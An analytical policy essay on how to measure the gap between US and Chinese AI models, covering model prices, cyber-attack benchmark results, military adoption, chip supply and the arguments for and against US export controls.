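Free downloads separate usage from revenue even further, because an open model can become widely used while its developer's sales hardly grow. Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2 and use it commercially under the permissive MIT licence, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains. Z.ai also sells access for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A company that runs the model on its own machines pays Z.ai nothing and doesn't appear in Z.ai's usage figures. Another firm can also host the model and keep the income.

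Revenue also differs for reasons unrelated to capability, because developers don't all have access to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese developers don't have to compete with them there. Outside China, a bank or government agency may refuse to send its data to a Chinese company, however good the model is.

A developer may also lack the chips to serve everyone who wants its model. Kimi K3 took an average of 56 minutes on each AA-Briefcase task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis attributes this partly to the slow speed of Moonshot's own service and partly to the many steps the model takes. The slow service may reflect a chip shortage, but K3 is also very large and so takes more computing to run.

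If chips are scarce, a developer has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Epoch AI's best guess in *what we learned from 1604 chinese ai job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often to serve users but rarely to train large models. That would ease the trade-off, although the job advertisements don't show how much computing power the labs have. Releasing a model's weights eases it too, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips, but those companies collect the fees.

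Revenue is still reasonable evidence of how much customers value American models, which benchmarks can't show. Customers who pay far more for an American model when they could have a Chinese one cheaply or for nothing presumably expect the difference to be worth the money. But that difference may include reliability, security, support and legal protection as well as capability. Customers also may not get everything the developer's best model can do, since Fable 5.2 automatically passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Revenue is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead the model is.

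### The price of a fixed capability

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI compared the model's cost with that of a US model of similar ability. It excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

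CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks, counting only those that both models solved. This is more informative than comparing token prices, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same task. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens, more than twice OpenAI's price, but it charged less than OpenAI for output and much less for input it had already processed.

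Codersera reports that three weeks later DeepSeek cut all three of these prices to a quarter of what they had been. If we apply the cut to CAISI's results and keep OpenAI's prices the same, DeepSeek is 65% to 88% cheaper than OpenAI on all seven tests. A cost comparison can therefore go out of date in a day, even if neither model changes.

Models of very different ability also differ widely in cost. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average AA-Briefcase task cost more than $31 with Claude Fable 5 and about four cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. None of the cheapest models came close to the best results. GLM-5.2 was a middle option, scoring about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a quarter of the cost.

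Chinese models have a reputation for low prices, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* calls them "drastically cheaper to use". Kimi K3 is an exception. It cost $10.57 per AA-Briefcase task in July, about ten times as much as Kimi K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8. Moonshot had raised its price per token, and K3 used almost three times as many output tokens per task as its predecessor. As Chinese developers approach the frontier, they may have to give up some of their price advantage.

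Measuring how fast a capability gets cheaper means choosing a score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it on each date. An end-of-July update of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index at about 2.8 cents per task. According to the blogger Simon Willison, models with similar or lower scores, including Kimi K2.6 from April, cost around ten times as much.

If we treated this as a tenfold fall in just over three months, the annual rate would be more than a thousandfold, which is hardly plausible as a trend. Prices fall in jumps when a cheap new model comes out. Kimi K2.6 may also not have been the cheapest model at its level, particularly after DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro. The example shows the price of a capability can fall sharply soon after the capability appears, but one pair of models is not enough to estimate a yearly rate.

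Competition is one reason for such falls. Until June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored at least 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. Six weeks later, six companies did, two of them Chinese. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that the cost of intelligence below the frontier "has collapsed".

Prices are also falling at the frontier. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the new model completes 2.3 times as many freelance projects. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempted project, the cost of each accepted project fell by about 65%.

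When K3 came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) raised the question of whether US labs can keep charging "top dollar" for the best models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the labs were "clearly worried". He argued that their executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models that posed no serious competitive threat.

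For economic value, the lag in months matters more than the gap in points. If Chinese developers match each new capability after about six months and its price then collapses, American companies can charge a premium for only about six months. A shorter lag would cut that time. But when progress speeds up, American companies have more new capabilities to sell in each six-month period, so their revenue could keep growing quickly even if the lag shrank a little.

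Chinese developers may not keep the cheaper end of the market either. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of the Pareto frontier for cost per task, the set of models that no rival beats on both score and cost. Bloomberg had attributed the Chinese labs' gains to their prices three months earlier, but by November a customer who wanted the best score at a given cost would often have needed an American model.

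## Military and security value

Sales figures are a poor guide to the military and security value of the US lead. A government may need a model that can do a particular task, a model that is better than its opponent's, or enough computing power to run thousands of copies of a model at once. Each need calls for a different measure of the gap.

### Thresholds

Some dangers are fully present once a model can do a certain task. Fogelson and colleagues cite reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability and automating a phishing campaign. Improvements beyond that threshold may add little harm. The relevant gap is then the time between one country's models reaching the threshold and the other's doing so, however far the leader has advanced in the meantime.

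The leading country can use its lead to prepare. Suppose important software contains 3,000 serious flaws that only a very capable model can find, and American defenders fix 500 a month from the day they get such a model. If an adversary gets an equally capable model four months later, 1,000 flaws will still be open, whereas a six-month lead would give the defenders time to fix them all.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that governments should judge Chinese AI by thresholds of this kind. In his view, relative rankings breed complacency when the US lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He plots scores on CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, in two ways. The first chart shows each country's best score over time, with the gap widening. The second adds approximate thresholds, from basic exploitation up to complex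 autonomous operations, and shows Chinese models climbing towards them. (The scores come from several testers, and some US developers used more capable software to run their models, which may exaggerate the gap.)

Remler wrote in June that Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex attacks, but could reach the next threshold in 2026. They seem to have done so within weeks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed their simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

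However, a threshold stays fixed only if defences don't improve. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. If American companies use AI to protect their networks, attackers will need a better model next year to carry out the same attacks.

### Contests

Other capabilities are useful only if the opponent's are worse. Fogelson and colleagues call the rewards from such capabilities positional. Their example is a contract that goes to the best model, and one military counterpart is a duel between two drones. If luck plays no part, the better drone wins every time, however small its advantage.

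Where luck plays a part, Fogelson and colleagues suggest using win rates or Elo ratings. Cutting an Elo lead from 400 points to 40 lowers the leader's chance of winning from 91% to 56%. But a war consists of many encounters, which can magnify a small advantage. If winning a war meant winning most of 101 independent encounters, a side with a 56% chance in each would win the war about 88% of the time. Real encounters aren't independent, because the losing side changes its tactics.

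The opponent also matters. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so making a chess program stronger no longer helps it against humans, though it still helps against other programs. In cyber operations, a Chinese attacker's model competes with the models American defenders use, not with American attack models. Attack and defence need not be on the same scale. Comparing the two countries' hacking scores therefore leaves out defence.

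Diplomats may value rank too. Around the time of the US–China summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries could have productive talks on AI "because we are in the lead", as reported in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That diplomatic advantage would depend on both governments believing that the US is ahead, whatever the size of its lead.

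### Quantity

An intelligence agency may have millions of messages to read, and an attacker may want to probe thousands of networks at once. The amount of work that models complete is roughly

(available compute ÷ compute per attempt) × success rate,

and the gap is the ratio between the two countries' totals.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of 7.2. If the US model succeeds on 60% of attempts and the Chinese model on 50%, with the same compute per attempt, the United States can complete 7.2 × 1.2, or 8.6, times as much work. If the Chinese model matches the US success rate, the United States can still complete 7.2 times as much work.

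A model that needs less computing per task can make up for some of the shortage of chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. The American Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If these prices reflected the computing used, the US advantage on such tasks would fall from a factor of 7.2 to 2.9. But prices also include the developer's profit margin, so the real saving in computing could be much smaller.

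An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it more times. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best US models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. At those rates, an attacker would need 22 attempts with K3 for a 90% chance of at least one success, but only two with the best US model. The 20 extra attempts might not matter to an attacker with plenty of computing power and no fear of discovery, but they could be a serious problem against a network with working alarms.

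Militaries that download free AI models still need chips to run and adapt them. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that military AI has to run continuously and at scale, and that adapting a general model to a job such as recognising targets also takes a lot of compute. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites evidence that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are seeking advanced chips designed in the United States.

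### Four months and 36 points behind

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that a lag and a score gap can describe the same model differently. CAISI found that the model was about six months behind overall, at the level of GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in hacking, at the level of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's significantly lower score than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software engineering test helps explain the difference.

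The scores on CAISI's two current hacking tests make the US lead look much larger.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 software. For each flaw, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and CAISI checks which of 16 possible achievements it reaches, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the percentage reached. GLM-5.2 scored 36 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview.

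The lag was short but the score gap was large because the US frontier had just jumped. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen. Those advances widened the gap but left the lag unchanged. If the frontier had risen from GLM-5.2's level by two points a month, the lag would still have been four months, but the gap would have been only eight points.

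By late July the gap had grown from 36 points to 44, even though the best Chinese score had risen. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Part of the increase in the gap may come from differences in testing, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the July comparison rather than its earlier 21.4%.

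K3 never ran code of its own choosing, and its 32% came entirely from partial progress. For someone worried about a threshold, that failure was the more important result. The best US models had succeeded on about half the tasks, so it would have been natural to expect a long wait before a Chinese model could do the same.

Less than four weeks later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This is the developer's own figure, so it isn't strictly comparable with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which has campaigned for tighter controls on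 China and so has a reason to emphasise the threat.

Researchers at Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a controlled test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

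Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so by this threshold the US lead was a little over four months. The July score gap gave almost no sign that this lead was about to end.

### The head start in cyber defence

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

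Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help an attacker. A four-month lead may be worth a lot to a company that updates its software within days, but almost nothing to a hospital or power company that takes a year.

The estimated lag in hacking depends on the task. AISI tested models on 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the exercises and almost seven on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

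Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models on that index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts the six to seven months back from October to March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview.

The most recent estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as an Anthropic model from June.

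| Tester | Chinese model | Type of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several hacking tests | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short exercises | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | new simulated networks | about 4 months |

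The last figure is the time from June to Kimi's release in October. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the wait was about a month longer for anyone who wanted to run the model privately.

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become better at hacking. An official who cares about relative position could reasonably say that little has changed since the summer. A hospital's security staff face a considerably worse situation, because attackers can now download models with hacking abilities that no downloadable model had in June.

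### Adoption by armed forces

Several defence analysts think that the quality of the best model matters much less than how quickly armed forces adopt AI. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces need years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

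Slow adoption alone doesn't make a lead worthless, though. The gap between the dates on which the two armed forces have a capability in use is

China's lag in models + China's adoption time − US adoption time.

If China is seven months behind in models and both militaries take three years to adopt them, China is still seven months behind in military use. If the PLA needs only two years and the US military still needs three, China is five months ahead. So The Cipher Brief's argument depends on China adopting models faster than the US, not just on adoption being slow.

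Most of the analysts think China has an advantage here. CSET describes the PLA as embracing prototypes and rapid purchasing, and urges the United States to reform its own system. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (FPRI, 2026) explains how the Chinese state uses procurement to move commercial techniques into military use, then expands the ones that work. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic argues that America's problem in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

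CSET researchers have written that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but betting on incremental gains, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. If so, a Chinese commander with last year's model may be better off than an American one waiting for approval to use this year's.

But none of this evidence gives the two adoption times in months. Much of it comes from purchasing records, including 2,857 PLA contract notices that CSET analysed. These records show what the PLA is buying, but not whether the systems work. Remler thinks at least some units have begun using Chinese models for intelligence work. He also notes that practical difficulties slow military adoption in China, even though companies there can't refuse to help.

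The PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by the middle of the century, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) of the RAND Corporation. On that timescale, a seven-month lead in 2026 matters mainly if it persists or affects what each side builds next.

Militaries can adopt AI much faster for some jobs than for others. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped the US military choose targets in Iran in 2026, where it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Current models suit planning and analysis because they can run in a data centre and take a few minutes to answer. Weapons often have too little power on board to run a large model, move too fast to wait for a remote one, and may lose their connection if it is jammed. Smaller models that keep most of a larger model's ability could eventually remove some of these limits.

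Military planning and analysis may require only a fairly low level of AI capability. Remler judged the best Chinese models good enough for selective military use when they scored about 50% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test on which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 55%. If he is right, a five-point difference on such a test matters less than whether officers trust the models and can connect them to their existing systems.

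Carnegie Endowment (2026) is sceptical about how much military AI has achieved so far, finding that its use in the Iran airstrikes brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. It also expects most barriers to adoption to fall in a total war with a country such as China, because political leaders would speed up research and approvals. Both sides would then adopt AI faster, so having the better model and more chips would matter more. The case for ignoring a lead of a few months is therefore weaker in the kind of war that most worries American planners than in peacetime.

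### The lack of public military data

A more basic objection is that no public data measure military value directly. Remler acknowledges that unclassified sources can't fully establish how ready Chinese models are for military use. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs nonpublic models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

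The objection is weakest for hacking thresholds, where the tests are close to the real activity. ExploitBench uses real flaws in Chrome's software, and the Firefox experiment used recent versions of the browser, which has 200 million users. A secret Chinese model could have crossed these thresholds before GLM-5.3 did, so the public date is the latest that China could have first crossed them.

It is hard to tell from this evidence how much the US lead in AI would help in a contest with China. None of the AISI and CAISI tests pits a Chinese attacker's model against an American defender's, and a 36-point gap on ExploitBench can't be converted into a probability of winning a conflict. A war against Iran is also weak evidence of how a war against an opponent with comparable AI would go.

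Quantity is easier to estimate, because researchers can count chips. But most chips in both countries serve companies and their customers, and nobody outside government knows how many the armed forces could take over in a crisis. The US advantage in chips available for military work could therefore be much smaller or larger than the national ratio of about seven to one.

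## Which measure each argument about export controls needs

The arguments for and against export controls depend on how far Chinese models trail American ones, or will trail them in a few years, and different arguments need different measures of that distance. Hardly anyone supports or opposes the controls for the sake of the compute ratio itself. Four arguments account for much of the debate in 2026.

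### "The controls have failed"

Alvin Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that the United States can preserve a lead in AI by denying China chips. Part of his case runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of the controls is to keep Chinese models well behind American ones.
2. The lag fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the US government was tightening the controls.
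3. If the controls worked, the lag would not have fallen.

The claim that the lag is falling needs a figure in months, calculated the same way at the start and end of the period. Graylin uses months, but both his figures favour his conclusion. By Epoch AI's September scores, the best Chinese model in April was five to six months behind, not the two or three he gives. His starting figure of 12–14 months is close to the longest lag Epoch found, in May 2024, so a comparison that starts there was likely to show a fall.

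Other critics of the controls use less suitable evidence. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* says the controls haven't created a significant gap "prima facie", and points out that DeepSeek V4 beat GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests. That compares the two models at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the gap has changed.

Graylin also notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April were Chinese, and that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. These figures support his broader claim that the advantage will go to whichever country spreads AI most widely through its economy. If he is right, the lag hardly matters, and the controls would be targeting the wrong thing even if they had lengthened it. But the figures don't show that the controls failed to hold back Chinese models.

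### "The controls are working"

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the controls in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The subtitle of McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives his reason: "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia". Defenders of the controls typically reason like this:

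1. The most capable models take enormous amounts of compute.
2. The controls hold down China's supply of good chips, and the US advantage in chips is growing.
3. Chinese models will therefore stay behind or fall further behind.

Most of the evidence concerns chips. An article for the Asia Society reports that the most advanced manufacturing process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, costs 40% to 50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC and has about a third of the yield of working chips. It describes a "widening compute moat". CalcSnippets reports that Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's output would then go from 25 times Huawei's to 50 times in a year.

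But the conclusion is about models, so it needs a measure of capability. The estimate that ten times the compute adds about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough conversion. Doubling the US advantage in training compute would add 2.7 points, or a little over two months at the recent US pace of 14 points a year. That would be hard to detect in a lag that has ranged from four months to 14. (Output of chips is also not the same as training compute, since Chinese developers use Nvidia chips too.)

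The compute gap can therefore grow a lot while the capability gap looks steady. A growing compute gap doesn't show that Chinese models are falling behind, and chips could still make a difference even if the lag is steady. If the aim is to run more copies of a model than China can, the ratio of available compute is close to the right measure without any conversion.

Anthropic's May essay *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* calls export controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. According to SolaScript (2026), the company had reported in February that distillation involved more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

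This explanation may be correct, but it makes the success of the controls hard to test, because defenders can treat a long lag as evidence that the controls are working and a short one as evidence that China got around them. Defenders could make their claim testable by predicting how much the lag should grow once the US closes the loopholes.

### "The controls buy time"

A more modest defence accepts that China will reach each capability eventually:

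1. The controls delay the date on which China gets there.
2. The United States can use the extra months for something it could not do as well later.
3. The benefit is greater than the cost of the controls, including lost sales and faster development of Chinese chips.

Anthropic makes an ambitious version of this case in its essay, arguing, according to HODL FM, that prompt action on smuggling, offshore computing and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". Anthropic expects AI that transforms society to arrive by 2028, so it thinks a lead in those years would matter more than usual.

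This argument needs a measure of how many months the controls add to the forward-looking lag, but its proponents usually cite the whole lead. If China would have been five months behind without the controls and is seven months behind with them, the controls have added two months.

A lead in Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months would be hard to achieve through compute alone. Extending the lead from seven months to 12 would mean adding almost 6 points to it on Epoch's index, at the recent US pace. By the same conversion as before, the US advantage in effective compute would have to grow to about 4.4 times its current size. A 24-month lead would require it to grow to about 160 times its current size. The conversion is uncertain, with plausible ranges of about 3 to 7 times for the 12-month lead and 60 to 700 times for the 24-month lead. Stopping distillation would help, because it would reduce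 what Chinese developers get out of each operation.

The claim that extra months of lead are useful needs its own evidence, because two more months help only people who would do something different with them. Even Graylin accepts that some controls might buy time to adapt and to strengthen military defences in case of direct conflict. But he writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that it planned operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

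Export controls may lengthen China's lag for a few years but shorten it afterwards. The Cipher Brief says the controls have "undoubtedly bought time" but have also encouraged a separate Chinese industry that relies less on American technology. Any estimate of the time gained therefore needs a stated period.

### "Dangerous capabilities will spread anyway"

The fourth argument is about preparing for Chinese progress, whether or not the controls slow it. Fogelson and colleagues supply its main premise, and Graylin draws a similar practical conclusion when he asks for as much spending on preparedness as on denial.

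1. Some capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a threshold.
2. Better hardware and algorithms will eventually bring developers with few chips to that threshold.
3. Once a developer has released such a model for download, nobody can take it back.
4. Governments should therefore prepare for the date on which that happens.

This argument needs a forecast of when attackers will first be able to use a model without effective safeguards, whichever country the model comes from. SPAR makes a similar point about Chinese open-weight models, which make a capability available worldwide regardless of which country is ahead. The US–China lag is useful here only because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

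Graylin's evidence of rapid spread is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos on hacking tests. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, but both models are American, and their developers can still monitor users and refuse requests. The first downloadable model known to build complete browser attacks on its own, GLM-5.3, came out more than four months after Mythos Preview. A hospital would have had months to prepare for GLM-5.3, instead of the 16 days it had before GPT-5.5.

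Fogelson and colleagues add that some dangers don't fit a threshold model. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of an attack, for example, keep increasing with capability and compute, so preparing for a single date isn't enough.

Preparation and export controls are compatible, though people often present them as alternatives. If controls delay the spread of a dangerous capability by three months, defenders have three more months to prepare. The disagreement is over how long the delay really is and what drawbacks come with it.

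### How the two sides talk past each other

Some disputes about export controls persist because one side compares the scores of US and Chinese models on the same date, while the other compares when they reached similar scores. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in early July 2026 that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a week later. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the lead at perhaps three to five months.

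By September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth place in Artificial Analysis' ranking because American companies had released better models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The United States had pulled away again in scores, but its lead over K3 measured in time was unchanged, because the new releases affected neither K3's abilities nor the date on which an American company had first matched them. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had agreed in July that China had caught up, also told Chow that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on".

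The two sides may also be comparing different models. Scaling01 argues that nobody would have said China was catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, which had presumably finished training when K3 came out. On that view, China's lag was shorter among public models than among the best models that existed.

This difference matters for domestic policy too. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump, cited K3 as evidence that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with policies such as bans on data centres and a proposal for agencies to approve models before release. A ban on data centres could reduce what American companies are able to build, while an approval process might mainly delay when customers get new models. That delay would shrink the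 public lag, but a US agency with early access would lose little.

A third misunderstanding is over whether the aim is to have a model that is good enough or one better than the opponent's. When the Trump administration approved H200 sales, former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan objected that America was "literally handing away our advantage". A Brookings article replied that export controls require weighing the particular advantage the United States wants to keep against other interests, such as its share of the world market. Graylin thinks armed forces need models that suit the task and have passed their tests, not the latest ones. If he is right, another leap by American companies would do little to reduce what China's military can do, though Sullivan would still welcome it because he values the advantage itself.

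### What the gap would have been without controls

Even people who agree on a measure can't read the effect of the controls from its trend. The effect is the difference between the actual lag and the lag China would have had without them, and nobody can observe the second number. If the actual lag is seven months, all of these are possible:

| Lag without controls | Actual lag | Effect of the controls |
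|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 5 months longer |
| 7 months | 7 months | none |
| 9 months | 7 months | 2 months shorter |

The last row would be true if a chip shortage had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods that more than made up for the shortage. The trend doesn't help to choose between the rows. If the lag had fallen from 14 months to seven with the controls in place, it might have fallen to two or only to nine without them.

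A shortage of chips in China isn't always the result of American policy. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. Eye on China explains that Beijing had told its customs agents to block the chips. Supply hardly changed after the US allowed the sales, so that decision is a poor test of what happens when controls loosen.

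Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year. Removing the controls would let a start-up buy more chips only if it could pay for them.

Both sides also make claims about how the Chinese chip industry would have developed without the controls. Graylin says the controls accelerated it. The Asia Society article points out that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, and argues that the controls mainly forced its companies to use worse products at a critical time. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which Gul says was trained entirely on Chinese chips, is consistent with both claims. Without the controls, Meituan might have trained a better model on Nvidia chips, or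 China might have taken longer to make chips good enough to train it.

We would learn more from comparing companies than from another national trend. Some Chinese developers rent most of their computing abroad, and others have their own supply at home. If the United States cuts off access to computing abroad, and over the next year the first group falls six months further behind while the second falls two months further behind, the four-month difference would be a rough estimate of the effect. It can only be rough because the companies differ in other ways and learn from one another's published models.

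### The November rule and the delayed models

On 19 November the United States began restricting Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as stopping companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions, and sets no target for the US lead in AI.

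Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count together towards the threshold.

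If each chip performs a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 760 H100s would take about five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. A data centre below the threshold could therefore support a good deal of research and smaller models, but not a training run at the 2026 frontier.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule exempts American companies if their suppliers file reports, and it also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. How much computing China loses will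 depend on how many licences the government grants.

Moonshot looks particularly exposed. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that the company rents the computing power for training its models, prefers overseas providers, and may not release Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

Moonshot reportedly expects that if it lost all its overseas computing, it would release a major model every 12 months instead of every six. The effect on its lag behind the US would depend on how good the later models were. Suppose every new Moonshot model is five months behind the US frontier at release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows from five months to 17 and averages 11. The longer wait adds three months to the average lag even though each model is as close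 to the frontier at release as before.

The effect would be much larger if each release brought only the improvement that Moonshot used to make in six months. Its progress on Epoch's index would slow from 13.8 points a year to about seven, which is half the speed of the US frontier. Moonshot would fall about six months further behind every year.

That forecast covers only one company, though, and Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The national lag would grow only if the strongest of the others also slowed down or were already too far behind to take Moonshot's place.

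Z.ai has also run late, but the rule can't be the main reason so far. The Business Times reports that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the chips and how much to the safeguards.

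On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai has made up for part of its compute shortage with better methods, as critics of the controls would expect. But a company with both the new design and plenty of chips would presumably do better still.

This evidence is all about compute and release schedules. A change in access to chips first affects how much computing a company can rent, then its release dates, and only later its models' scores. Every published gap up to early December 2026 therefore reflects the computing that Chinese companies had before the rule, so none of them can show whether the rule works.

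### Better ways to report the gap

Fogelson and colleagues want analysts to treat the choice of measure as a substantive decision, because it implies a view about how AI capabilities matter. A government could write down its value function before citing any figure. For example, it might write, "The controls should delay by at least six months the first downloadable model that can break into an up-to-date browser without human help." This statement specifies the capability, the kind of model and the size of the effect, and it makes a Chinese model's rank on Arena irrelevant.

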